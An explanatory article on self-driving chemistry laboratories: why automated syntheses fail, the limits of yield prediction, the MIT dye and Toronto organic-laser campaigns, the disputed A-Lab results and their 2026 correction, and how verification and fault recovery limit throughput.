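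A route lists reactions but not the conditions for running them. Another part of ASKCOS predicts the reagents, catalyst, solvent and concentrations. Jensen calls predicting these conditions a major challenge because accurate data are limited, and his team had to supplement the predictions with checks and rules of thumb. On an earlier MIT platform, chemists completed the recipes themselves, sometimes by running experiments. One of its developers, Jamison, explains in Robohub's *Guided by AI, robotic platform automates molecule manufacture* that the chemical literature lacks enough detail to turn a suggested route directly into instructions for a machine.

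| Link in the chain | What the software predicts | What the prediction is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Properties such as colour | Measurements of earlier molecules |
| Route | Which reactions lead to the molecule | Published reactions |
| Conditions | Reagents, catalyst, solvent, concentrations | Published recipes, often incomplete, plus rules |
| Reaction | Main product and yield | Published reactions, robotic datasets, laboratory notebooks |
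| Purification | Which method will isolate the product | Mostly rules and trial runs |
| Measurement | Amount of product, from the light it absorbs | Absorption of known compounds |

These predictions are least reliable for unusual molecules, which are often the ones researchers hope to discover. A planner may suggest a reaction because it worked on thousands of other molecules, but another group in the new molecule can react first or block the catalyst.

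### How failures multiply

The success rates of a route's steps multiply, just as their yields do. If step i of n succeeds with probability pᵢ, the whole route succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

provided the failures are independent. Five steps that each succeed 80% of the time deliver the product in about 33% of attempts (illustrative). For the whole route to succeed 80% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

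Failed attempts also use up reactions. If each of the five steps again succeeds 80% of the time, an attempt takes an average of 3.4 reactions before it fails or finishes. Only a third of attempts finish, so the laboratory runs about ten reactions for each molecule it completes, twice the number of steps in the route.

Repeating each failed step once under different conditions, again with an 80% chance of success, would raise the success rate to 96% for each step and 82% for the whole route. In practice, the gain is smaller because a molecule that fails under one set of conditions is more likely to fail under the next.

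A route can also fail because too little material is left to continue, even when every reaction works. For example, if a route starts with 10 micromoles, each step has a yield of 40%, and the robot needs at least 1 micromole to continue (illustrative figures), the route ends after three steps with only 0.64 micromoles left.

*Autonomous experimentation for molecular discovery applications* (Canty, 2024) describes how the MIT platform handled reactions that gave some product but too little for the next step. An algorithm looked up the conditions of related reactions and proposed several to try, giving more weight to those with many good results on similar molecules. Per well, this was about as effective as raising the temperature, but one plate could hold several different conditions, whereas each new temperature needed its own plate.

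### What goes wrong in the laboratory

Starting materials can often undergo side reactions as well as the intended one. Seifrid and colleagues describe a Suzuki coupling, a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two carbon atoms, in which a double bond could flip into the wrong geometry. This gave an unwanted product with the same atoms as the intended one. The amount that formed depended on the ligand attached to the palladium, and the team ran 192 reactions in four days to find conditions that favoured the intended product.

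Even a familiar reaction can surprise the people who discovered it. *Computer-Generated, Mechanistic Networks Assist in Assigning the Outcomes of Complex Multicomponent Reactions* describes a reaction that had reliably produced one family of dyes in good yields at scales above 10 grams. When the chemists later tried to make more dyes in the family, relatively small changes to the starting materials had unexpected effects. To help work out what had formed, they used software that generates possible reaction mechanisms.

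Flat, rigid molecules such as dyes and laser materials tend to stack together and drop out of solution, which can clog the equipment. A product that stays dissolved at a reaction temperature of 65 °C may form a solid as the mixture cools in the tube to the detector. On the MIT platform, a person had to fix clogs in the chromatography instrument, among other errors.

Some reagents react with water or oxygen before the intended reaction can happen. Suppose a robot runs a reaction with 10 micromoles of such a reagent in 0.2 grams of solvent (illustrative figures). If the solvent contains 0.05% water by weight, that is 5.6 micromoles of water, enough to destroy more than half of the reagent. Seifrid and colleagues enclosed their synthesis robot in a glovebox, a sealed chamber that keeps out air and moisture. A recipe written for a glovebox may fail on an open bench, even if the robot follows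 it exactly.

**Impure reagents.** An impurity does the most damage when it disables the catalyst, because a reaction contains so little catalyst. Seifrid and colleagues' couplings use 5 palladium atoms for every 100 molecules of one partner and 300 of the other. If, for illustration, 1% of the second partner were an impurity that binds palladium one to one, it could tie up 3 of the 5 palladium atoms. The planner would receive a low yield and might rate the recipe as poor, although a fresh bottle of the reagent would solve the problem.

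A reaction leaves the product mixed with unused reagents, by-products and catalyst. Chemists purify it by extraction, evaporation, filtration or chromatography, and adjust the method to the mixture. A robot that makes hundreds of different molecules needs a purification method that works for all of them or a way to choose one for each.

The Toronto laser laboratory avoided much of this problem through its choice of chemistry. Its building blocks carry a protecting group called MIDA, which makes intermediates stick to a short silica column in one solvent mixture and wash off in another. The robot can therefore purify many different intermediates the same way, but only if they still carry the group.

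### Why yield predictors do worse on real records

The published accuracy of yield predictors, which estimate how much product a reaction will give, depends heavily on the data. In *Prediction of chemical reaction yields using deep learning*, Schwaller, Vaucher and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on results from a robot that had combined a small set of ingredients in almost every possible way. The network explained about 95% of the variation in yields left out of its training data. The same approach explained only about 12% to 20% of the variation for reactions taken from patents.

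Reaction yields are also hard to predict from laboratory notebooks. In *On the use of real-world datasets for reaction yield prediction* (2023), Saebi, Nan and colleagues describe a neural network that matched or beat the best earlier models on two designed datasets. When they trained it on notebook records from a large pharmaceutical company, it had no useful predictive power.

Models predict reactions better in designed datasets than in laboratory notebooks mainly because a designed dataset makes the test easier. Suppose a robot combines 20 starting materials, 10 ligands and 20 additives, which gives 4,000 reactions (illustrative figures), and the researchers hide 30% of them at random. Each starting material still appears in about 140 of the visible reactions, so the model only has to fill gaps in a table. In a notebook, a starting material may appear only once. A fairer test would hide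 every reaction that contains a given ingredient, since a discovery campaign keeps introducing new ingredients.

Notebook yields also vary for reasons that aren't recorded in the training data. One chemist may purify a product carefully and lose a third of it, while another estimates the yield from the crude mixture. Notebook data are both scarce and systematically biased, and Oh, Fang and colleagues warn in *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* that either problem may make predictions unreliable.

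Published data have a further bias because chemists rarely report reactions that failed. Suppose 60 of every 100 attempts at a type of reaction succeed, and the literature contains all 60 successes but only 5 of the 40 failures (illustrative figures). A model trained on the literature would estimate a success rate of 92%. For a route of five such reactions, it would predict success 67% of the time, whereas the true figure would be 8%. The bias also hides the conditions to avoid. If every published example uses dry solvent, a model can't learn from them that wet solvent matters.

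### Models that follow the mechanism

Many earlier reaction predictors go from starting materials to products in one step, much as software translates a sentence. They don't force the atoms to balance, so they can predict a product containing an atom that was never in the flask. *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction* (Joung et al., *Nature*, 2025) introduces FlowER, a model that represents a reaction as a redistribution of electrons between atoms. FlowER tracks every atom and electron, so it cannot create or lose any, and it predicts the small steps by which bonds break and form.

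This helps especially with side reactions. A model that predicts intermediate steps can show where a mixture might take a different path, and a chemist can check whether each step is plausible. FlowER also adapted to unfamiliar reaction types after training on relatively few examples, which is useful for a laboratory whose chemistry is rare in the literature.

FlowER does not solve the yield problem, because a correct mechanism shows what can form, but the yield also depends on how fast the competing paths are, how pure the reagents are and how much product survives purification. FlowER was trained on patent reactions that leave out certain metals and some kinds of catalysis, so it may be less useful for the palladium couplings that many self-driving laboratories rely on.

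### The dye programme

In *Autonomous, multiproperty-driven molecular discovery* (2023), Koscher, Canty and colleagues used MIT's dye platform to look for molecules with particular values of three properties: the wavelength of light they absorb, how they divide between oil and water, and how well they survive light and oxygen. The platform made molecules in 96-well plates, measured them and used the results to retrain the property models.

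According to Jensen, who led the work, the platform attempted more than 3,000 reactions, and more than 1,000 gave the predicted product. So roughly two in three failed, even though the software had chosen the routes partly for how well they suited the equipment. Jensen counts 318 new molecules completed, or one for every nine or ten reactions attempted.

The published paper gives a slightly lower total. In the first study, the platform explored four rarely reported molecular cores and made 294 new molecules in three rounds. In the second, it used the improved models to find nine top performers. The 2023 preprint, *Autonomous, multi-property-driven molecular discovery*, reported 312 new molecules and six top performers. These add up to Jensen's 318, so he probably used the preprint's figures.

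The property predictions improved much faster than the synthesis. After three rounds, their errors were close to the measurement uncertainty. The platform could then predict a dye's colour quite reliably, but it still had no comparable way to predict whether it could make the dye. Better property models make each molecule that reaches the plate reader more useful, but they barely change the number of failed reactions.

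### The organic-laser programme

An organic laser uses a carbon-based molecule to amplify light. Such lasers could be flexible and cheap, and chemists could tune their colour by changing the molecule. Researchers had tested only 10 to 20 new materials in the few decades before the Toronto group began, according to a 2024 news release from the Acceleration Consortium.

The first screen in *A Materials Acceleration Platform for Organic Laser Discovery* found eight potential candidates from measurements in solution. The team tested four in thin films, and two performed as well as the best materials then known. Four is a small sample, but the result suggests that solution measurements alone were not enough. Molecules in a film sit close together and can absorb or quench each other's light.

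Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues then ran the much larger search mentioned in the first section, in which five laboratories shared a planner. *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Science* in 2024. The building blocks could be combined into more than 150,000 molecules. In two months the laboratories made and tested over 1,000 of these, and 21 amplified light better than the previous best materials, as Chemistry World reported. The team made larger amounts of selected molecules and confirmed the best one's performance in a thin-film device.

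About 2% of the tested molecules were therefore top performers. The planner never chose the other 149,000, so they do not count as failures. The figure of 1,000 includes only molecules that reached the test, so the success rate of the synthesis cannot be calculated from it.

Poor solubility was a weakness of this campaign. For the follow-up, *A self-driving lab for discovering tunable and soluble organic lasers* (2025, published in a journal in 2026), the group designed molecules to dissolve better. Each has a central unit with a fluorene, a rigid group of three fused rings, on either side. Long carbon chains on the fluorenes keep the molecules apart in solution. The robot makes each molecule in one operation by joining two fluorenes to a central unit, and suppliers sell many different central units.

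*Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery*, a first-hand account of the follow-up, describes how people designed 252 candidates and used density functional theory to select 51 that should emit at wavelengths above 500 nanometres. The robot could make, isolate and measure about 15 a day, so the 51 would take four daily batches. Two were especially promising because they emitted in the near infrared, above 700 nanometres, where organic molecules usually lose most of their energy as heat. People chose the molecules and organised the batches, so the follow-up was an automated screen rather than a closed loop.

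| Programme | Proposed or possible | Made and measured | Best candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyes, exploration | 10% to 20% of designs had a purchasable route | 294 | Not the aim |
| Dyes, second study | Not counted here | Not counted here | 9 |
| Lasers, 2024 | Over 150,000 | Over 1,000 | 21 |
| Lasers, follow-up | 252 | 51 selected | 2 |

The campaign took only two months of a much longer project. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who directs the Acceleration Consortium, began planning the project in 2018 and hoped to cut the time to commercialisation from 25 years to two and a half. In 2024 he put it at six years, with commercialisation still under way. Two months is about 3% of six years, so a faster robot would have shortened the project very little. Much of the remaining time presumably went into building the laboratories, which a second project could reuse.

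### What a film measurement leaves out

To test a laser material as a solid, the laboratory has to turn it into a thin film. Manufacturers and researchers often use vacuum deposition, which heats the material until it evaporates and then lets it condense on a cold surface. This gives good control over the film's thickness and how the molecules pack. But the deposition is slow, and pumping out the chamber makes every run longer.

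For the follow-up, the Toronto group chose spin coating. The laboratory puts a drop of solution on a plate and spins it, so that the liquid spreads out and the solvent evaporates. In one typical recipe the plate spins for 60 seconds. Such a quick method suits a search through many candidates. Solubility mattered so much because the method starts from a solution, so the search excludes any molecule that dissolves badly, even one that would work well in a vacuum-deposited device.

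The usual film test measures amplified spontaneous emission. Researchers illuminate a stripe of the film with a pulsed laser and slowly raise the laser's energy. Above a threshold, light travelling along the stripe triggers more emission, and the output suddenly becomes brighter and spans a narrower range of colours. A low threshold is a good sign. According to *Chalcogen-Influenced Benzochalcogenazolo-Based N,O‑Coordinated Difluoroboron Complexes*, researchers typically measure this threshold instead of the true lasing threshold to save time and money.

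A working laser also needs a resonator, a structure that repeatedly sends the light back through the material. A good emitter in a poor resonator may not lase. If the device runs on electricity, its contacts absorb some of the light. The current also heats the film and can leave molecules in long-lived excited states that absorb still more light. *Closed-Loop AI Enables Organic Continuous-Wave Laser* identifies heat and optical losses as the main obstacles to a laser that shines continuously, and a test with brief pulses largely avoids both.

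The film's composition also affects the result. In *Ultrahigh-radiance TTA-based OLED with 13 kA cm−2 current injection*, researchers mixed a light-emitting molecule into a host material and varied its share. The threshold fell as the share rose to 5% by weight, then increased. A laboratory that tests every candidate at a single concentration may therefore reject a molecule that works well at a different concentration.

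None of these tests measures how long a device will last. According to the first-hand account of the follow-up, device fabrication and long-term stability are later stages that would need even more repetitive experiments. The 21 molecules and the two infrared emitters are laser candidates, chosen by a measurement that is a reasonable first filter.

### Narrowing the gap

Laboratories should record why a reaction failed, not just enter a yield of zero. A reaction that gives no product or the wrong product is evidence about the chemistry, while a product that sticks to the filter is evidence about the equipment. Jensen's platform saved the conditions and outcome of every attempt, so its roughly 2,000 unsuccessful reactions could become training data. Laboratories can share such records in the Open Reaction Database.

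**Testing the risky step first, on a small scale, can shorten the work.** Suppose a route takes five days and its last step works for only 40% of molecules, while the other steps always work (illustrative figures). Ten routes take 50 days and deliver four products, or 12.5 days each. If a half-day test on a similar, purchasable molecule could show which last steps would fail, the laboratory would spend 5 days on tests and 20 on the four good routes, or about 6 days per product. No real test is that reliable, but one that takes a tenth as long as the full route can still save time.

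Predicted reactions can be tested cheaply on a very small scale. The company Molecule.one (2025) reports that it has run more than 300,000 microlitre-scale reactions and now runs 12,000 a week. At that rate, it could match the dye programme's total number of reactions in under two days, though the dye platform also made and purified a chain of intermediates. Yields often fall when chemists scale a reaction up, as happened with three of the four RoboChem-Flex reactions, so small tests are more useful for ruling out routes than for predicting their yields at larger scale.

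**Syntheses fail less often when designs are limited to what the platform can make reliably.** A five-step route in which each step succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance of success. Raising each step to 95% would increase that to 77%, and shortening the route to a single step at 80% would help about as much. The laser follow-up improved reliability and shortened the route by using one well-known reaction and one operation. *Algorithm-driven, phenotype-directed bioactive molecular discovery* applies the same idea to biology. Its robots joined building blocks using a single class of rhodium-catalysed reaction, and algorithms chose which blocks to combine in two rounds of testing on cells.

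This choice limits novelty. A laboratory that only couples purchased rings can find new combinations of those rings, but not new kinds of ring. If the best laser molecule contains a bond that the Suzuki reaction can't form, searching the 150,000 candidates won't find it, and nothing in the results will show that it exists. Such a search can also look more successful than a broader one because fewer syntheses fail. Milad Abolhasani, who was not involved in the laser work, told Chemistry World that the field must move beyond liquid-phase organic synthesis and handle more challenging reaction conditions.

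Restricting a laboratory to reliable chemistry still leaves room for discovery. The robot made the two infrared emitters by a routine reaction, yet they belong to families that laser researchers had largely neglected. In Koscher and colleagues' work, the novelty was in four rarely reported cores, to which the platform attached more ordinary groups. A laboratory could also set aside some of its reactions for molecules outside its reliable chemistry. If it used 10% of its reactions on routes that succeed a tenth as often as its usual ones (illustrative figures), it would finish about 9% fewer molecules overall, and about 1% of those would be of a kind it could not otherwise have found.

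## Checking that the robot made what it reports

When a laboratory mistakes a failed synthesis for a success, it reports a material it hasn't made, and its planner bases later experiments on a false result. Resolving such a mistake can take far longer than running the experiments. In November 2023, the developers of Berkeley's A-Lab reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon disputed nearly all of these claims, and *Nature* published a correction in 2026.

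### The A-Lab's loop

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues took their targets from the Materials Project database. They chose entries that had a calculated energy on or near the hull and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of crystals known from experiments.

Software then proposed up to five recipes for each target, based on 33,343 procedures from 24,304 publications. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, MgNi(PO₃)₄, the first recipe used the most common source of each element. For the others, the software looked up recipes for similar materials. The closest material was a barium magnesium phosphate, so the software copied its recipe and replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. Another model predicted a temperature for each recipe, and the software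 used the average, 900 °C, for all five so that they could share a furnace.

Three robot arms did the physical work. One weighed out and mixed the powders, one moved along a four-metre rail to load the furnaces, and one prepared the fired samples for X-ray diffraction. Early on, according to Sisson, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

One program identified the crystals in each sample, and another estimated the amount of each. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory stopped working on that target. Otherwise, the software revised the recipe.

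The revisions sometimes worked well. Four recipes for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, failed at 1,100 °C, probably because the mixtures melted and cooled into glass. At 800 °C they produced two simpler phosphates, which would release only 0.008 eV per atom on forming the target, too little to drive the reaction. The software then tried two new combinations of ingredients. One formed a different intermediate at 900 °C, which would release 0.077 eV per atom on forming the target, and the yield of the target reached 75% at 1,000 °C. The search took 13 samples.

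For another target, the software had 72 possible combinations of ingredients and temperature. It stopped after finding that all of them followed one of two reaction paths, neither of which led to the target.

The A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World, or about 357 over the 17 days and six per target. It reportedly made 41 of its 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. People later made two more, one by firing it at a higher temperature and the other by regrinding and reheating the sample.

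### Fitting a diffraction pattern

A diffractometer sends X-rays into a powder and records how strongly it scatters them at each angle. The atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers, and the reflections from these layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which produces peaks. Bragg's law gives the angles:

λ = 2d sin θ.

Here λ is the X-ray wavelength, d is the distance after which the layers repeat, and 2θ is the angle between the incoming and outgoing beams. With a common copper source (λ = 0.154 nanometres), layers that repeat every 0.42 nanometres give a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. The peak positions therefore show the dimensions of the repeating unit, and the peak heights depend on which atoms it contains and where they are.

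Chemists test a proposed structure by Rietveld refinement. Software calculates the pattern that the structure should give, then adjusts its dimensions, the grain size and the amount of each compound until the calculated curve comes as close as possible to the measured one. The usual measure of the remaining difference is

R_wp = √[Σ w(y_meas − y_calc)² / Σ w y_meas²],

where y is the intensity at each angle and w gives more weight to the more precise points. A lower value means a closer fit.

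The A-Lab used a program trained by reinforcement learning to make these adjustments. Training rewarded it for lowering R_wp and penalised it for taking too many steps. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns from a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide. The program estimated the proportions correctly, but two familiar powders are much easier to analyse than an unfamiliar compound of four or five elements.

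The reference patterns were also uncertain, because the team had calculated rather than measured structures for its targets. Density functional theory overestimates the volume of a crystal by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks. The team trained another model to correct this, and it reduced the average error to 1.8%.

### Why a good fit can be wrong

A close fit shows that the proposed structure could have produced the pattern, but a different structure or a mixture might fit just as well. Peaks from different compounds often overlap. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that one A-Lab target, an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, shares several peak positions with plain magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Complicated crystals are especially risky because their many peaks and adjustable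 atomic positions can let them match part of a pattern by chance.

R_wp doesn't show whether an error is important. A slightly wrong peak shape can raise it as much as a measured peak that is absent from the model. The wrong shape may not matter, but the absent peak means that the sample contains something else or that the whole structure is wrong.

The most common problem in the A-Lab's results was disorder, the random mixing of atoms that standard DFT calculations leave out. In the predicted crystal of one target, Mg₃NiO₄, layers that contain nickel alternate with layers that don't, so the structure repeats every 0.42 nanometres and should give a diffraction peak at 21.1°. If the metals mix at random, all the layers have the same average composition, the structure repeats every 0.21 nanometres, and this peak disappears.

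The peak was missing from the measured pattern. The width of the repeating unit also matched a random mixture. The unit is 0.4214 nanometres wide in pure magnesium oxide and 0.4172 in pure nickel oxide, and it measured 0.4203 in the A-Lab's sample. If the width changes in proportion to the composition, about 26% of the metal atoms were nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The sample was therefore almost certainly a random mixture of two oxides that chemists have studied for decades.

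X-rays can't always show whether two elements in a compound are ordered or randomly mixed. They scatter from electrons, so ordering produces a strong peak only if the two elements have very different numbers of electrons. Nickel and antimony differ enough, and the strong peak expected from ordering was absent in one target that contained both. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table, so ordered and random versions of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have almost identical patterns. For a vanadium compound, the peak that would have revealed ordering lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10°.

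### The critique and the reply

Robert Palgrave of University College London raised the first objections on X soon after the paper appeared. He then joined Leeman, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to examine all 43 products, including the two that people had helped to make. The A-Lab team had estimated that the target made up more than half of the sample in 36 of these. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of those 36.

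| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Compound already in the ICSD | 3 |

The A-Lab's model fitted the sample intended to be Ba₂ZrSnO₆ poorly, missing several clear peaks. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with a mixture of two known barium compounds and two of the starting materials, tin oxide and zirconium oxide.

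Only one sample, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had no problem. The A-Lab had made it by revising its recipe, but it wasn't new, because mineralogists described a natural form in 2023, after the team had submitted its paper. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had probably made two other targets as predicted, both already known. That gave a success rate of 3 out of 58, or 5%, with no new materials.

The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published charts, which lowered the quality of the data, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. Where X-rays can't distinguish the ordered crystal from the disordered one, the data also can't prove that the A-Lab failed to make the ordered one. But the burden of proof still lay with the team claiming a discovery, because a known compound explained the same data.

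Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave's first objections on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could produce better fits, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable aim for a robotics project, but the team also claimed to have made specific new compounds, and better fits were needed to support that claim.

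Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach seemed better suited to molecules. Changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way, whereas one element can replace another in an inorganic solid without changing the structure. Several of the A-Lab's products had identical diffraction patterns for this reason, but the software counted them as different new compounds.

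### What the correction changed

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in *Author Correction* (2026) that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They removed a further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They also clarified that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". Reviewers assessed the re-analysis.

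The corrected paper lists 57 targets, so the success rate is 36/57, or 63%.

| Count | Made | Targets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| Corrected, inconclusive results not counted as made | 36 | 57 | 63% |
| Corrected, if all four inconclusive targets did form | 40 | 57 | 70% |
| Leeman and colleagues' assessment | 3 | 58 | 5% |

The 63% includes some impure samples. In seven of the original 41, the target made up less than half of the product. If the original purity estimates were right, 29 to 33 of the 57 targets (51% to 58%) made up more than half of a sample.

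The gap between 63% and 5% comes partly from different definitions of success. Leeman and colleagues required evidence that the atoms had the predicted order. Szymanski and colleagues apparently accept a compound with the right composition and basic structure, since they still count as successes several compounds whose known versions are disordered. The re-analysis also replaced the poor automated fits, the other main objection.

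The correction therefore supports the claim that a robot made most of its targets without people choosing the recipes, although staff still had to fix stoppages. It does not establish that the materials were new to science. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) likewise argues that results from self-driving laboratories in general can show that a system made its targets under stated criteria, but that novelty needs separate evidence.

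Even the 63% is a poor guide to how often the A-Lab would succeed with new materials. In the corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 44 of the 57 targets. The robot made 32 to 36 of these (73% to 82%), depending on which four results were inconclusive. It made at most four (31%) of the 13 targets without an earlier report. Leeman and colleagues considered the original fits for three of those four too poor to prove anything. They found that the expected pattern of the fourth was almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate.

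### How to check a reported material

The easiest check needs no new measurement. The laboratory lists the known compounds that its ingredients could form, along with the ingredients themselves and disordered versions of the target, and tries to fit the pattern with those. It should claim the new structure only if that structure fits clearly better.

Researchers can then check for what X-ray diffraction misses by using an electron microscope with an X-ray detector to measure the elements in individual grains. Szymanski and colleagues did this with a failed calcium chromium phosphate sample and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the expected 0.66, so more than 40% of the phosphorus had evaporated. Measuring the average composition of the whole sample is much less useful. If the robot weighs the ingredients correctly and nothing evaporates, the average matches the target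 even if nothing reacted.

Neutron diffraction can distinguish some neighbouring elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays, but it requires a reactor or an accelerator. Single-crystal diffraction is more reliable than powder diffraction, but someone first has to grow the crystal. Laboratories that make molecules can more easily add a second method to the loop. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2024), from the group that built Liverpool's mobile robot, reports three workflows that combine methods such as NMR and mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of molecules.

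The laboratory should repeat the synthesis from freshly weighed ingredients, since measuring the same powder twice tests only the instrument. A repeat synthesis can expose a weighing error or a mislabelled crucible, but not a fault in the analysis software, which will make the same error on the second sample.

A novelty search has to cover more than one database and more than one way of writing a formula. The ICSD lists the tin and antimony target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, as Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, with the numbers halved and the elements in a different order, so a search for the exact formula would miss it. The search should also cover mixtures with slightly different proportions, and the laboratory should repeat it just before publication. One A-Lab target, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, appeared in a journal in September 2022, after the developers of the stability predictions had taken their copy of the ICSD.

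Experts can find a common fault by reviewing a random sample of the results instead of all of them. If 24 of 36 results share the same fault, as Leeman and colleagues found with ordering, a random sample of five will almost certainly include at least one of them. Sampling is much worse at finding isolated errors. If four of 40 results are wrong (an illustrative figure), a random sample of ten has a 30% chance of missing all four. Experts therefore need to review every material a paper presents as a discovery.

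Publishing the raw data lets other groups repeat the analysis. Leeman and colleagues recovered the A-Lab's patterns by digitising the calculated fit and the difference curve on each chart and adding them together. With a file of the intensity at each angle and the instrument settings, they would have had better data without this work.

### How checking limits the output

Suppose a laboratory reports r results a week, experts have W hours a week to check them, each check takes h hours, and a share q of the checked results holds up. The number of verified results per week is then

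V = q × the smaller of r and W/h.

The A-Lab reported 40 successes in 17 days, or 16.5 a week, and the re-analysis confirmed 90% of them. The figures below show the output if one expert spent 40 hours a week checking results. The checking times are illustrative.

| Hours per check | Results checked per week | Verified per week | Added to the backlog per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 0 |
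| 4 | 10 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 14 |

Once a check takes more than about 2.4 hours, the expert limits the output, and a faster robot doesn't increase it. At eight hours per check, verifying the results of the 17-day campaign would take eight weeks. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if it has to wait for people to analyse its samples. Sisson reported in June 2026 that people still had to verify and interpret the results of autonomous experiments.

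A laboratory looking for new materials can reduce this work by checking results in two stages, first with software and then with an expert. If software could match half of the 16.5 weekly results to known compounds, the expert would have about eight left to check. At four hours each, these would take about 33 hours, which fits into a working week. The software would have to be reliable, because the expert would never see a new material that had been misidentified as a known one.

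## Keeping the laboratory running without people

A self-driving laboratory needs people to keep it running as well as to check its results. Its nominal throughput is calculated from the speed of its equipment, with no allowance for faults. In practice the equipment sometimes stops, and output then depends on how soon someone restarts it.

### How small faults add up

Suppose each sample goes through 12 handling steps, such as picking up a vial or closing a furnace door, and each step works 99.5% of the time (illustrative figures). If the faults are independent, all 12 steps work for 94.2% of samples (0.995¹²). Faults interrupt the other 6% or so, causing nearly three stoppages in a day of 48 samples.

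A line that handles 48 samples a day takes half an hour per sample. If each interruption stops the whole line for R hours, the average time per sample rises to 0.5 + 0.058R hours, and the daily output falls to 24/(0.5 + 0.058R) samples.

| Time to recover (illustrative) | Samples per day | Share of nominal throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 47 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 43 | 90% |
| 4 hours | 33 | 68% |
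| 8 hours | 25 | 52% |

With an eight-hour recovery time, doubling the robot's speed would raise output from 25 samples a day to only about 33. Cutting recovery time to one hour would raise it to 43 without a faster robot.

Nights are the hardest to cover. With staff away from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., the line could finish 30 samples if it never stopped. But only 16% of nights would pass without a stoppage, and if nobody could restart the line before morning, it would finish an average of 13 samples. If each step worked 99.9% of the time, 70% of nights would pass without a stoppage and the average would rise to 25.

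### Faults that stop the line

At Berkeley's A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor container can halt the work, and the robots can't always reset themselves. According to Sisson, a graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack alert in the middle of the night. The student can log in remotely, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

Staff can restart a program by logging in remotely, but physical faults, such as a fallen vial, usually require someone in the laboratory. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, tested whether people could clear such faults remotely by steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching video from a camera on its wrist. They staged three faults: a robot stopped halfway through moving a vial, a missing vial holder, and a dropped vial.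 Six people with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts. With the better of two control schemes, they cleared the fault about 80% of the time. In the other attempts, they hit something, overextended the arm or triggered its force limit.

In a separate exercise, eight people had to steer the arm around obstacles and line up two markers, and they improved with practice. Fewer than half of the attempts in the first two rounds succeeded, but everyone succeeded in the sixth. Successful attempts without guidance took an average of 77 seconds, so steering the arm may take much less of the recovery time than noticing the alert and working out what went wrong. Wu and colleagues did not measure those delays, and their staged faults were simpler than many real ones.

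Remote repair could be valuable even if it can't fix every fault. For illustration, suppose a remote operator clears 80% of faults within ten minutes and the rest wait eight hours. The average recovery time is then 1.7 hours, and the line produces about 40 samples a day instead of 25.

### Faults that corrupt the data

Some faults don't stop the robot. If a pipette draws up an air bubble or delivers only part of a dose, the laboratory goes on to measure the wrong mixture. Throughput looks normal, but the planning algorithm learns from a false result.

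Liquid handlers that cost $100,000 to $300,000 can detect many pipetting faults from the pressure in the pipette. The OT-2, a cheaper robot common in university laboratories, has no pressure sensor. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) added a webcam and software that compares the pipette's appearance with images of normal operation. They staged each fault five times. The system caught the missing tip every time, but only three of five partial doses of red dye and three of five of yellow. It caught all ten partial doses of dye when a vision-language model, which interprets images, examined every well. With water, it caught none of the five partial doses without the vision-language model and only one with it, which is a serious gap because many laboratory liquids are colourless.

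The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a fault, soon enough to save most of a plate. Checking every well with the vision-language model would cost an estimated $10.33 per plate, compared with $1.63 for checking only the doubtful ones.

A run can also go wrong because the program is faulty, even if the robot follows it perfectly. *AEGIS* includes a check of the program before the run. Setty and colleagues tested this check partly on 11 published protocols that were supposed to be correct, two of which reused a pipette tip where a fresh one was needed.

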